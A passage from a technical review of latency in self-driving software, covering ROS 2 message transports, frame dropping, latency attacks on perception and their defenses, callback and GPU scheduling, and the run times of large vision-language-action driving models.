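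In *ipc_shared_ptr*, Ishikawa-Aso, Yano and colleagues (2026) compared Agnocast, which they developed, with iceoryx2, the successor to iceoryx. With 200 topics, each carrying 100 messages a second to two receivers, 99.9% of Agnocast's messages arrived within 71 µs, compared with 208 µs for iceoryx2. The test favored Agnocast because they set iceoryx2's receivers to check for messages only once every 100 µs. The send and receive operations themselves were faster in iceoryx2.

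Agnocast also slows down more as receivers are added, because it makes a separate system call to wake each one. With 32 receivers per topic, its 99.9th percentile latency was 702 µs, compared with 248 µs for iceoryx2. Autoware has one topic with 35 receivers, but half of its 227 topics have only one receiver.

These differences matter little for driving. Both transports stayed under a millisecond in these two tests, and Ishikawa-Aso and colleagues say typical Autoware callbacks take several to tens of milliseconds. For existing ROS 2 software, support for variable-size messages is a better reason to choose Agnocast. Unlike iceoryx2, Agnocast also keeps a crashed sender's stored messages available to programs that start later. However, it needs a kernel module, and Ishikawa-Aso and Kato advise against using it with untrusted receivers, because these can read the sender's memory.

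### Processing fewer frames and smaller images

Better transport can't help much when the neural networks are too slow for the camera. Liu and colleagues ran three networks on one GPU to detect objects, find lanes and label every pixel of the image. Each took 257 to 366 ms on average, while a new frame arrived every 33 ms. The three results for a frame were combined almost two seconds after the camera captured it.

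Old frames caused much of that delay. In a test where each network had its own GPU, some of the threads ROS used to receive images still picked up frames 10 to 15 behind the newest. A frame's combined result also had to wait for the slowest network.

The PP-DNN system selects frames and image regions. It shrinks each image to 25 by 25 gray pixels and compares it with the previous one. If the similarity score is below 0.95, the frame is critical, meaning that the networks should process it. Otherwise, a small, fast tracker checks whether it has lost objects or whether their outlines have shifted. Certain traffic situations also make a frame critical, as does too long a gap since the last critical frame, because small changes can add up.

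PP-DNN then looks for the image regions that contain the tracked objects. It can cut out one large rectangle or several small ones, and it picks whichever needs less computation. Smaller regions don't always need less computation, because some detectors enlarge small images before processing them.

A dispatcher decides which of three networks receive each frame. If one network has missed its deadline, the frame goes only to that network. Frames that show a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian crossing, go to all three. In other cases, the dispatcher drops the frame for any network that has fallen too far behind. With a 200 ms time budget and 30 frames a second, a network can fall at most six frames behind before this happens.

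For skipped frames, a predictor shifts the last detected objects according to their tracked motion and publishes the result as if it were new. The other programs therefore keep getting updates while the networks are busy.

Liu and colleagues replayed 2,629 recorded camera frames and switched the parts on one at a time. The last column gives the share of objects the system detected, compared with running the detector on every frame offline.

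| Version | Frames with a combined result | Average delay | Objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames to all networks | 8.6% | 1,989 ms | 15% |
| Dispatcher | 8.1% | 434 ms | 56% |
| Dispatcher and image regions | 10.0% | 571 ms | 44% |
| Dispatcher and predictor | 73.2% | 276 ms | 48% |
| Full PP-DNN | 62.5% | 349 ms | 42% |

Most of the improvement came from dropping outdated frames. Using the dispatcher alone, a design taken from the earlier system Prophet, cut the delay by 78% and detected more objects than using the full system. The sevenfold rise in combined results comes almost entirely from the predictor, so most of those results are extrapolations, not new detections. Selecting image regions increased the delay and worsened object detection on these recordings. On a second dataset, with only 12 frames a second, the versions with PP-DNN's parts all detected 47 to 48% of objects,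 compared with 28% without them.

Liu and colleagues also report delay figures that can't all describe the same runs. For the version without any of these parts, they give an average of 1,989 ms and a maximum of 2,072 ms, but a 99th percentile of 815 ms. The benefit of skipping old frames is plausible, since the queue example predicts it, but its exact size is uncertain.

### When dropping frames does harm

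A tracker matches an object from one frame to the next partly by predicting its position. At 30 frames a second, a 4.5 m car crossing in front of the camera at 15 m/s moves 0.5 m between frames, so its old and new outlines share 80% of the total area they cover. At five frames a second, it moves 3 m and they share only 20%. A tracker can allow for this movement if it has an estimate of the car's speed, but it has none for a car that has just appeared.

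Software that drops frames can miss short events. If a pedestrian is visible for 150 ms through a gap between parked vans, a 10 Hz camera captures them in only one or two frames, so dropping one frame may mean missing the pedestrian entirely. The software also needs more than four evenly spaced frames a second to track a turn signal that flashes twice a second, or it can mistake the signal for a steady light.

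Dropped frames cause more harm when software combines data from several sensors. If the camera and lidar programs each independently drop one frame in six, only 69% of moments have data from both. Pairing frames from different moments increases the time disparity. Dropping frames from the same moments in both streams is better, and requires the kind of coordination that PP-DNN's dispatcher provides.

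Some messages don't replace the ones before them. A new camera image makes the last one mostly obsolete, but a gyroscope reading describes how the car turned during one short interval. Losing that reading leaves a gap in the estimated heading unless the software fills it in. Similarly, a routine message must not overwrite a one-time order to stop. Messages like these need a queue, and a program fast enough to keep it short. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend SIM where fresh data matter more than complete data.

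### Deliberate overload

Processing time depends on the sensor input, so an attacker can try to slow the software down with a specially made input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. Many target non-maximum suppression, the step in object detection that compares overlapping candidate boxes to remove duplicates. In the worst case, doubling the number of boxes quadruples the number of comparisons. *Overload* (2023), an early paper on such attacks, used altered images to produce large numbers of false boxes. According to the survey, this increased processing time to as much as ten times normal.

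A large increase in one step may matter little overall. In one attack in the survey, the number of candidates rose from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. If a step normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $A$ times slower, the whole pipeline becomes

$$1 + f(A - 1)$$

times slower, provided the steps run one after another. SlowTrack, an attack on object trackers, made tracking about 454 times slower on average and the camera pipeline 28 times slower. By this formula, tracking normally took only about 6% of the time. In simulation, cars crashed in about 95% of runs under SlowTrack, compared with 30% under earlier attacks.

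Trackers are vulnerable to attacks that create false objects, because those objects accumulate. A tracker compares new detections with every object already on its list, and it keeps each object on the list for a while after the object is last detected. On an NVIDIA Jetson computer, the SlowTrack attack raised the number of objects on the list from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. The tracker would then be too slow for a 10 Hz sensor, which produces new data every 100 ms.

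Some newer detectors don't need non-maximum suppression, and their running time doesn't depend on the number of objects. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found that an attack could still overload the tracker that processes the detections. When they changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels, the detector and a common tracker together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal, and no frame missed its 33 ms deadline. With changes four times as large and a different tracker, processing took up to 13.5 times as long and every frame missed the deadline.

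The practical danger is harder to judge. The *TrackFlood* attack requires access to the digital image inside the car and knowledge of the exact detector. The survey also describes how Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four attacks on non-maximum suppression. None worked across different detector versions or sizes, and on a GPU the extra work in this step couldn't take long enough to exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 ms. Other researchers have slowed perception with projected light, or with false data sent from one vehicle to another. The vehicle-to-vehicle attack delayed each frame by more than three seconds on a test vehicle, but the survey's comparison includes no full road test of a perception attack.

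The most direct defense is to limit how many objects enter a slow step. Many detectors cap the number of objects they report, but they apply the cap after removing duplicates, too late to avoid the slow comparisons. *Overload* describes a limit on the candidates that enter the duplicate-removal step, but engineers have to adjust it for each type of computer. In the survey's example, a limit inside a tracker reduced the tracking time under SlowTrack from 140 to 12.6 ms, and removing likely false objects reduced it further to 6.3 ms. The tracker ran on time again but did not regain its accuracy.

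Limits on detections can also discard real objects. In *TrackFlood*, a cap of ten detections per frame nearly eliminated the slowdown for one detector but kept only 42% of the objects it normally reported. For another detector, which reported about six objects per frame, the same cap kept 95% of them but removed less than half of the slowdown. Even without an attacker, a crowded crossing can exceed the limit, and the software may then discard a real pedestrian.

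Another defense is to train the detector to produce fewer false candidates under attack, as *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) did. Gu and colleagues report that this raised the detector's speed during an attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small Jetson computer, enough to keep up with a camera that captures 30 frames a second.

The survey found no defense shown to limit the work of an entire pipeline under attack. The difficulty became clear when the tracker limit's developers tried it with a tracker that also compares the appearance of objects. The appearance step ran before the limit took effect and used 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on each frame.

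## Sharing processors and GPUs among driving tasks

A program that keeps up with its sensor on an idle computer can fall behind on a busy one. In a car, dozens of callbacks share a few processor cores, and most of the neural networks share one GPU. Other programs can make a callback start later and take longer to run.

### Why the same code takes different times

Some programs have more work to do in some scenes than in others. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the GPU tasks of a self-driving bus. An object detector that always receives 640 × 640-pixel images took 19.8 ± 1.2 ms. A program that aligns lidar sweeps of 22,000 to 65,000 points took 21.3 ± 3.9 ms. The path finder, which works on maps of different sizes, took 8.0 ± 2.9 ms. Proportionally, the path finder's run time varied six times as much as the detector's.

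Run times also vary when the input stays the same. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to its cores. If another program has replaced that data with its own, the processor has to fetch it again from main memory, which is much slower. The fetch can take even longer if other cores are using main memory at the same time, or if the GPU is, on chips where it shares that memory. Many chips also change their clock speed to save power or stay cool.

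In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured these effects by running five image-classification networks on a workstation, 50,000 times each. The program that started each run had its own processor core, while programs on the other cores wrote to disk and used a lot of memory. One network had a median run time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took 98 ms longer than its fastest, which is almost the full 100 ms between sweeps of a 10 Hz lidar. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to a rare stall on the processor side. Each run still had to go through the GPU's driver and the operating system, which the program shared with everything else on the machine.

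### The default ROS 2 executor

In ROS 2, two schedulers decide when a callback runs. Linux chooses which thread gets a processor core, and the executor inside that thread chooses the callback. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the default, single-threaded executor chooses callbacks.

The executor works in rounds. At the start of each round, it checks with the middleware which callbacks have work waiting and adds each of them to a ready set once. It then runs them one at a time, each to completion. Timers run first, followed by subscriptions (callbacks that a message starts) and then a few rarer types. Callbacks of the same type run in the order in which the program created them, so changing that order in the setup code also changes their priority. The executor checks for new work only when the ready set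 is empty.

Suppose one executor handles four callbacks. A timer callback publishes the car's position every 20 ms and takes 5 ms to run. A logging callback takes 15 ms, a callback that updates the passenger display takes 30 ms, and an urgent callback that checks for obstacles takes 5 ms.

| Time | New work | What the executor runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Position timer, log message, display message | Position timer, until 5 ms |
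| 5 ms | | Logging, until 20 ms |
| 6 ms | Obstacle message | Still logging |
| 20 ms | Position timer | Display, until 50 ms |
| 40 ms | Position timer | Still the display |
| 50 ms | | New round: position timer, until 55 ms |
| 55 ms | | Obstacle check, until 60 ms |

The obstacle check takes 5 ms to run but finishes 54 ms after its message arrives. When logging ends at 20 ms, the obstacle message has been waiting for 14 ms, but the executor starts the display update because only the display is in the ready set.

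The position timer also loses a release. It fires at 20 ms and again at 40 ms, but the ready set can hold it only once, so it runs once. The rest of the software gets a new position after 50 ms instead of 20. Messages are slightly less affected because they stay in a queue. But a subscription handles only one message per round, so if two arrive every round, it falls further behind each time.

One advantage of the rounds is that every callback in the ready set gets a turn, so a busy high-priority callback can't block the others forever. The multi-threaded executor lacks this protection. Casini and colleagues report that it can postpone a low-priority callback indefinitely, because it refills the ready set while that callback is still waiting and then runs the newly added callbacks first. The extra threads also often help less than developers expect, because by default all of a node's callbacks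 belong to one group, and only one callback in a group can run at a time.

This description applies to the ROS 2 releases from 2020 to 2024. Earlier versions checked timers continuously, and some later development has moved toward running callbacks in order of arrival.

### Executors that follow priorities

An events executor gives every message and timer expiry its own entry in a queue and checks for new entries after each callback, rather than working in rounds. It therefore loses no releases. But the standard version takes the oldest entry first, so in the example it would still update the display before checking for obstacles. The check would finish at 55 ms instead of 60 ms.

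The ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* (2026) announced a multithreaded events executor that uses 10 to 15% less processor time than the older executors. The developers had planned to make an executor of this type the default, according to their post *ROS2 "State of the Events Executors"*. A later *Proposal* to merge the executors counted seven in the C++ and Python libraries, so two cars running ROS 2 may schedule the same callbacks quite differently.

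PiCAS (Choi et al., 2021) is one of several approaches that add priorities. It assigns them to whole chains of callbacks according to their timing needs and importance, and distributes the nodes among executors so that the chains interfere with each other less often. If the braking chain in the example had the highest priority, the obstacle check would start as soon as logging ended and finish at 25 ms.

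Bell, Teper and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor*, replaced the queue in the events executor. Their version can use fixed priorities, with the most frequent timers first, or earliest deadline first (EDF), where the callback with the nearest deadline runs next. A ROS 2 message doesn't record the priority of the callback that sent it, so Bell and colleagues use a single core and run only one callback at a time. Any message that appears when a callback ends must then have come from that callback, and the callback that receives the message inherits the sender's priority.

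Bell and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of Autoware, on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4. Excluding the slowest 0.3% of runs, the time from the lidars to the collision check stayed below 25 ms, which was 63% less than with the default executor and 61% less than with the standard events executor. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the priorities rather than from abolishing the rounds. The design needs middleware that delivers the newest message first, and they know of none for ROS 2. This did not affect the test because no topic ever had two messages waiting.

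None of these executors can interrupt a callback once it has started. Other executors give each callback its own thread, so Linux can pause the logging callback at 6 ms and finish the obstacle check at 11 ms. Developers then have to protect any data that two callbacks share, because one callback can interrupt the other halfway through a change. One version also requires that each topic have only one publisher per period, so some existing software can't use it.

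Few of these executors are ready for a production car. Casini and colleagues list the state of the public code. The PiCAS code, for example, last changed in February 2023 and targets a ROS 2 release from 2019.

### Local deadlines in Autoware

Earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling needs a deadline for every callback, and Autoware's structure makes it hard to derive those deadlines from the end-to-end limit. Some callbacks pick messages from a queue by timestamp, and others take every message in the queue. The data flow also contains loops. For example, the node that matches lidar sweeps to the map starts from the last position estimate, which depends on earlier matches.

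Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Work-in-Progress*, cut the callback graph wherever data waits for a callback instead of triggering it, which avoids tracing data through these queues and loops. Each resulting part has a single starting point and one or more outputs, each with its own deadline. The scheduler prioritizes a callback that leads to several outputs by the earliest of their deadlines. For example, if a callback feeds one output due in 40 ms and another due in 100 ms, the scheduler treats it as due in 40 ms.

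Yano and Azumi simulated their scheduler on seven processor cores, with run times drawn from measurements of Autoware. At every load level, it met all deadlines in a larger share of the simulations than two other schedulers, one of which gave priority to the most frequent tasks. However, each callback's run time stayed fixed throughout each simulation, so the results don't account for how run times vary within a drive.

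The method also assumes that the car is safe whenever every part meets its local deadline. Yano and Azumi base this assumption on experience with such systems and leave the choice of deadlines to the designer. If the deadlines are too long, the brakes can receive their command too late even when every part is on time.

### Why GPUs are harder to schedule

A neural network runs on a GPU as a series of kernels, which are small programs that the GPU runs in many parallel threads (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system). The processor launches the kernels into a queue called a stream, and the GPU runs each stream's kernels in order. Kernels from different streams can run at the same time and compete for the same computing units, cache and memory.

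NVIDIA's GPU drivers are closed-source, so engineers can't change how the drivers choose among streams. Developers can give a stream a priority, but the RTX 3070 Ti graphics card that Zhu and colleagues tested offers only six levels. A high-priority stream also can't interrupt work that has already started. When Zhu and colleagues gave a camera detector higher priority than a lidar detector and ran the two together, the camera detector's 95th-percentile delay still rose by 30%.

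A scheduler on the processor also can't determine how much work the GPU has left, because software launches all the kernels without waiting for any to finish. It does this to keep launch time from adding to the total run time. Launching the camera detector's 323 kernels takes 7 ms, about a third of the detector's 20 ms on the GPU.

Han, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications* that ROS, Cyber RT and ERDOS schedule only processor threads and leave the GPU to its own hardware scheduler. Developers also tend to send every neural network to the GPU because it is the fastest option, so networks queue there while other accelerators on the chip sit idle. Their system, XAuto, divides each program into stages and works out in advance where each stage should run. It may send a network to a slower accelerator because the wait there is shorter.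 On Autoware's perception software, XAuto reduced end-to-end latency by a factor of 1.61 compared with ROS 2.

In PAAM, a 2024 system by Enright and colleagues, callbacks send their GPU work to a server, which passes it to the GPU in order of the chains' priorities. According to Casini and colleagues, PAAM cut the latency of critical chains by up to 91%. It requires changes to each program's source code, which carmakers often don't have for software they buy from suppliers.

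*Hummingbird* (2026) lets urgent tasks interrupt others on NVIDIA GPUs within microseconds, but its developers built it for GPU clusters. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses interference by controlling which kernels of a task may run together. It adjusts how much of the work runs in parallel and makes some kernels wait for others. This reduced the worst-case time by up to 32.8%, which suggests that running as much as possible at once is a poor way to meet a deadline.

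### UrgenGo on a self-driving bus

UrgenGo, a system by Zhu and colleagues, is designed to schedule GPU work without access to the driver or the programs. It replaces the library through which programs call the GPU with one that has the same functions. The programs run unchanged, but UrgenGo can alter or delay each kernel launch.

It ranks the chains by urgency. If a sensor frame arrives at time $t_a$, its chain has a deadline of $D$ after that, and the remaining steps need an estimated time $E$, then the urgency at time $t$ is

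$$\frac{1}{t_a + D - E - t}$$

The denominator is the slack, which is how long the chain can wait and still meet its deadline. One of the bus's lidar chains has a deadline of 120 ms and needs about 46 ms of computing, so it starts with 74 ms of slack. If it waits 60 ms, the slack drops to 14 ms and the urgency becomes about five times as high. Once the slack is negative, the chain can't finish in time, and UrgenGo abandons that frame before starting the next task.

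One way UrgenGo uses urgency is stream binding. When a task launches its first kernel, UrgenGo assigns the task to a stream whose priority matches its urgency. The task's remaining kernels must stay on that stream, because each needs the results of the one before. UrgenGo reserves the highest of the six priority levels for chains whose urgency exceeds a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of values they had recorded.

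Urgency can change while those kernels run, so UrgenGo also delays launches. Before launching a kernel, it checks a shared list of active kernels. If a kernel from another chain is above the threshold, the less urgent task sleeps for 1 ms and checks again. Kernels that use less than a tenth of the GPU may launch anyway, since they hardly interfere with other kernels.

Both methods need a fairly accurate estimate of the remaining work. UrgenGo looks up each kernel's usual run time in a table of measurements that Zhu and colleagues made beforehand. It also inserts a checkpoint after about every 0.5 ms of GPU work. At each checkpoint, the processor waits for the previous batch of kernels to finish while the GPU works on the current one, so the GPU is never idle.

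Zhu and colleagues worked with a self-driving startup to build 11 chains for a bus with three lidars and six cameras. The chains detect and track objects, recognize faces and traffic signs, locate the bus, plan its path, calibrate its sensors and generate text with a language model. The bus recorded data on a campus for two weeks. Most tests replayed these recordings with ten of the chains, four of which had their deadlines halved from 120 to 60 ms. The table gives the share of missed deadlines, averaged over the chains. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

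| Test | UrgenGo | PAAM | Standard NVIDIA scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the normal frame rate | 3.8% | about 9.7% | about 18% |
| Normal frame rate | 6.4% | about 14% | about 20% |
| Deadline test on a smaller Jetson computer | 7.8% | 20.1% | 29.9% |

The headline result of 61% fewer missed deadlines than PAAM comes from the test at 90% of the normal rate. The reduction was 54% at the normal rate and 48% in a two-hour live run. Stream binding alone lowered the miss rate by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for delayed launches.

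UrgenGo barely reduced the chains' average latency, which was 74.0 ms compared with 74.7 ms for PAAM. The gain came from delaying the chains that had time to spare.

But UrgenGo prioritizes work by urgency regardless of importance, so a face-recognition frame close to its deadline can hold up path planning. The average in the table also counts a miss in either chain equally. Because UrgenGo puts all the executors into a single process so that their kernels can share the GPU, a crash in one node can take down every chain. The bus still missed about one deadline in 16 at the normal frame rate, so software that uses UrgenGo needs a way to handle missed deadlines, such as the exception code in D3.

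### GPU partitions and loops that stay on the GPU

Engineers can instead divide the GPU and give each task a fixed share of its computing units. Other tasks then can't take those units, even if they are more urgent or badly written. However, units in one partition can sit idle while tasks queue in another. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) measured the effects of partitioning on an accelerator for driving models. Partitioning reduced the overhead of switching between tasks, since each switch disturbed only one partition, but it slightly increased idle time at low and medium loads.

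Partitioning the computing units doesn't remove the delays on the processor side. Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA remove them with GPU-resident execution. The processor sets up the program once, launches it as a single graph of kernels that repeats on the GPU, and then has nothing to do until shutdown. The network card writes each camera frame straight into GPU memory. A small kernel checks for a new frame, and if there is one, the remaining kernels process it and write the result to the output.

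Sinha and colleagues tested this with a 60 Hz camera connected to a monitor. They switched on a light in front of the camera and timed how long it took to appear on the screen. When the processor controlled each frame, the delay averaged 16.2 ms, and the slowest and fastest runs differed by 4.83 ms. With GPU-resident execution, the delay averaged 12.8 ms and the difference was 0.66 ms. The spread of the software's own processing time fell from 1.70 to 0.01 ms.

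For a car with a 100 ms budget, preventing rare long stalls matters more than saving three or four milliseconds, so the earlier test with disk and memory load is more relevant. Each of the five networks had run times that varied by less than 0.09 ms when it ran entirely on the GPU, including the one whose run times had differed by 98 ms.

This predictability requires developers to set the memory layout, kernel order, GPU share and GPU clock speed before the program starts. The kernels run one after another, even where some could run in parallel. A loop can't use other loops' computing units to process a difficult scene, as chains can in UrgenGo. The loops still share cache and memory bandwidth, and their slowest runs became slower when Sinha and colleagues increased the number of loops from one to five.

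Nobody has yet demonstrated the method in a car. The framework has no defined way for two loops to exchange data, so a driving stack's separate perception and planning programs couldn't move onto the GPU unchanged. Direct motor control is also future work. For now, the framework suits a self-contained task with a constant workload, such as preparing camera images for the detectors.

### Near obstacles and distant background

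A priority inversion occurs when urgent work waits for less urgent work, as when the display update ran before the obstacle check. It can also happen inside a neural network, where none of these schedulers can prevent it. A detector normally applies the same operations to every part of an image, so the result for a pedestrian 14 m away comes out only after the network has also processed a parked truck 70 m away, the buildings and the sky.

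One remedy is to cut the image into regions and schedule each region separately. Lidar gives the distance to each object, and software projects the object's position onto the camera image and cuts out a rectangle around it. Each rectangle gets a deadline based on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian is 1 s away and the truck 5 s away, so the network classifies the pedestrian first. If a newer picture of the truck arrives before the network processes the old one, the software discards the old one.

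A new rectangle may be more urgent than the one the network is processing. Designers therefore divide the network into stages and let the scheduler switch between rectangles after each stage. They can also add an output to the early stages, so that a distant object gets a rough classification even if there is no time to run the later ones. Processing small rectangles one at a time uses a GPU inefficiently, so the scheduler groups rectangles of the same size that are at the same stage. Adding background objects to an urgent group makes better use of the GPU but can delay the urgent result.

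Time to collision is too long to use as a deadline. An obstacle 40 m ahead is 2.9 s away at 50 km/h, but by the stopping formula the car has to start braking within 1.9 s. Time to collision is also a poor measure of importance, because the planner has to account for a red light 60 m away even though the car is not going to collide with it. The software also has to process the whole image from time to time, because an object that the lidar misses gets no rectangle. Cutting out regions can even take more time than it saves, as Liu and colleagues found when they added this step to their own system.

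### Separating critical tasks or sharing efficiently

A car's computers form what engineers call a mixed-criticality system, meaning that they run tasks whose failures have very different consequences. For example, a late braking command can kill someone, while a late display update annoys a passenger. Engineers can strictly separate the critical tasks by giving them their own cores, memory or computers, or they can let all tasks share whatever is free.

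Sharing a processor makes sense because tasks usually take less than their worst-case run time. *Partitioned Scheduling for DAG Tasks Considering Probabilistic Execution Time* (2025) describes each run time as a probability distribution instead of a single upper bound. Its scheduler can accept a set of tasks that would overload the processor if all of them took their longest time at once. It therefore guarantees only a probability of meeting the deadline, and the accuracy of that probability depends on the measurements behind the distributions. If congested junctions are rare in the recordings, the estimate will be too high for heavy traffic, when several tasks slow down together.

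Casini and colleagues describe an executor by Wu and colleagues that combines exclusive threads, which run only critical callbacks, with shared threads, which run both critical and ordinary ones. It schedules critical chains by earliest deadline first (EDF), and ordinary chains take turns. ROS-Llama lets developers set a latency goal for each important chain and the order in which to drop those goals during an overload. It measures the software as it runs and adjusts the shares of processor time accordingly. Its tests used a small indoor robot, where a wrong adjustment does little harm.

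Separating some tasks wastes much more computing capacity than separating others. A controller that needs at most 5 ms in every 30 ms takes up a sixth of one core, so reserving that time wastes very little even if the controller usually finishes early. Reserving GPU time for perception wastes far more, as the traffic-light figures from Apollo's cars showed. It makes sense to separate the controller and the emergency stop strictly and to let the perception networks share the GPU under a scheduler like UrgenGo, with task importance added to its ranking.

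However, reserving a core is not enough for the emergency stop, because the 98 ms stall in Sinha and colleagues' tests hit a program that had a core to itself. An emergency stop that must work while the main computer is overloaded should run on a separate computer, or at least on a part of the chip with its own memory and operating system. It should also be simple enough to run without the main GPU.

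## Driving models that take longer than one camera frame

Some self-driving systems replace most of the driving software with a single learned model. These models can be very large, and many of the large ones take about 0.4 to 5 seconds to plan one path. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 12 to 150 newer images.

### Two kinds of large driving model

A vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving is a language model that takes in camera images and a navigation instruction and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Many VLA models first write a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down for a pedestrian. Developers hope that the language model's general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data.

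A world-action model learns to predict both how the scene will change and how the car should move. *Trailblazer-F* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) studies two such models. SimWAM learns from future video during training but generates only the path while driving. DriveWAM also does video computation while driving, which makes it much slower.

In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters. The model first encodes four frames from each of four cameras as tokens, the small units of data that a language model works with. It then reads thousands of image and text tokens and stores intermediate results for each.

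Next, the model writes its reasoning one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so each needs another pass through the model. The reasoning is only about 16 tokens long, but at nearly 18 ms per token, this stage takes longer than any other. Finally, the model refines a random path in eight steps, each of which needs a pass through a separate network.

Refinement takes up most of a world-action model's running time. On an in-vehicle computer, SimWAM ran in 1.7 seconds, and its ten refinement steps took 1.3 seconds of that.

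### Measured latencies

The table gives average times for one planned path. The Alpamayo figures are from Li, Liang and colleagues. *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the A100 figure for its own VLA model and the higher of the two figures for ORION, an earlier VLA model. The remaining figures are from Hu, Huang and colleagues, some from a second paper, *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026).

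| Model | Hardware | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation GPU) | 717 ms | 10 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor (embedded computer) | 3,770 ms | 52 m |
| MindDrive | A100 (data-center GPU) | about 540 ms | 7.5 m |
| MindDrive | L20 (data-center GPU) | 443 ms | 6.2 m |
| ORION | Probably A100 | about 1,106 ms | 15 m |
| ORION | L20 | 521 ms | 7.2 m |
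| SimWAM | Jetson Orin in a vehicle | 1,710 ms | 24 m |
| DriveWAM | Jetson Orin in a vehicle | 5,105 ms | 71 m |

The two figures for ORION differ by a factor of 2.1, although both are for a version with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. Different GPUs can't easily explain this, because MindDrive's two figures differ by a factor of only 1.2. The measurements may have used different numerical precision, or ORION may have generated different amounts of text before planning.

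A model's running time also depends on the load on the computer and the number of candidate paths it produces. MindDrive's time rose from 443 to 546 ms when it shared the L20 with Autoware. On the workstation GPU, Alpamayo takes 717 ms to produce one path and 2,610 ms to produce six, from which a planner could choose.

Papers also use "latency" for different quantities. Hu and colleagues split ORION's language model in two, so that a processor runs the second half while the GPU starts on the next frame. They report that this cut latency from about 520 to just over 400 ms, but they are measuring the time between outputs. Each frame took 760 ms to pass through the split model, up from 520 ms. The car got new paths more often, but they were based on older images. The split also reduced the GPU memory ORION needed, so the model could run alongside Autoware on a GPU that was otherwise too small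 for both.

All of these are research measurements. Robotaxi operators' own figures would be more useful, but Waymo's latency report, mentioned earlier, gives no number.

### Avoiding repeated work

FlashDrive speeds up every stage of Alpamayo. On the workstation GPU, it cut the total time from 717 to 151 ms.

| Stage | Original | FlashDrive | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding images | 87 ms | 12 ms | Encode only the newest frame |
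| Reading the context | 165 ms | 47 ms | Reuse stored results for older frames |
| Writing the reasoning | 272 ms | 45 ms | Guess several tokens, then check them together |
| Refining the path | 193 ms | 47 ms | Reuse earlier results in four of eight steps |

The first two savings come from the overlap between successive inputs. When the four-frame window moves forward by one frame, three of the frames stay the same, so FlashDrive reuses their stored results. These results are slightly wrong in the new window because the model computed them alongside a frame that has since dropped out. Reusing them raised the average error of the planned path by about 0.3 m. Li, Liang and colleagues removed nearly all of the added error by retraining only the network that produces the path.

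To speed up the reasoning, a small draft model predicts eight tokens at once, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those before the first wrong one. On average it accepts 5.6 tokens per pass, so a 16-token explanation needs about three passes. The method works well here because driving explanations are short and follow a fixed pattern.

In the refinement stage, the early steps determine the rough path, such as which lane to take, and the last ones make it physically plausible. The middle steps change little, so FlashDrive reuses an earlier result for four of them. It also saves time by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits and launching each stage's GPU kernels together as one graph.

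These changes barely affected accuracy on recorded drives. The average error of a single path over 6.4 seconds fell from 1.71 to 1.57 m, while the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.77 to 0.84 m. In 100 simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road fell from 0.41 to 0.32. With only 100 drives, chance could explain these differences. The model still left the road in about a third of them, so it is far from ready to drive alone.

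FlashDrive needs a workstation GPU to reach 151 ms. On the Jetson Thor it still takes 944 ms, and it may take longer in real driving. The tests moved the window forward by one frame every 100 ms, but nine new frames would arrive during a 944 ms run, so the next window would contain no frames the model had already processed. To keep the saving from reusing earlier work, developers would have to space the frames about a second apart or encode each frame as it arrives.

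### Checking several refinement steps at once

Trailblazer-F applies the same guess-and-check idea to the refinement stage of world-action models. In SimWAM and DriveWAM, each intermediate path consists of eight points, each with a position and a heading. Each path is only 24 numbers, so a small network can guess the results of all ten refinement steps at once.

The large model then computes its own next step from each guess, all in parallel. If its result is close enough to the next guess at all eight points, it keeps that guess. At the first mismatch, it uses its own result instead and computes the remaining steps one at a time. On average, about seven of the ten guesses pass, so the process takes roughly three rounds of computation instead of ten.

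On the vehicle-mounted Orin, this cut SimWAM's time from 1,710 to 870 ms and DriveWAM's from 5,105 to 3,733 ms. Planning scores on more than 12,000 recorded scenes changed by less than 0.1 points out of 100. Without the checking, the small network produced a path in 74 ms on an L20, but SimWAM's score fell from 86 to 34.

Average run times are not enough to judge a system with deadlines, because the number of accepted guesses differs from scene to scene and makes run times vary more. The standard deviation over ten runs rose from 49 to 149 ms for SimWAM and from 262 to 778 ms for DriveWAM. If the first guess fails, the large model has to do almost all the steps in sequence, which saves no time. An engineer who needs a guaranteed bound on run time must therefore allow for the original time or stop the refinement early. FlashDrive's token guessing has the same weakness.

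### Separating slow reasoning from fast control

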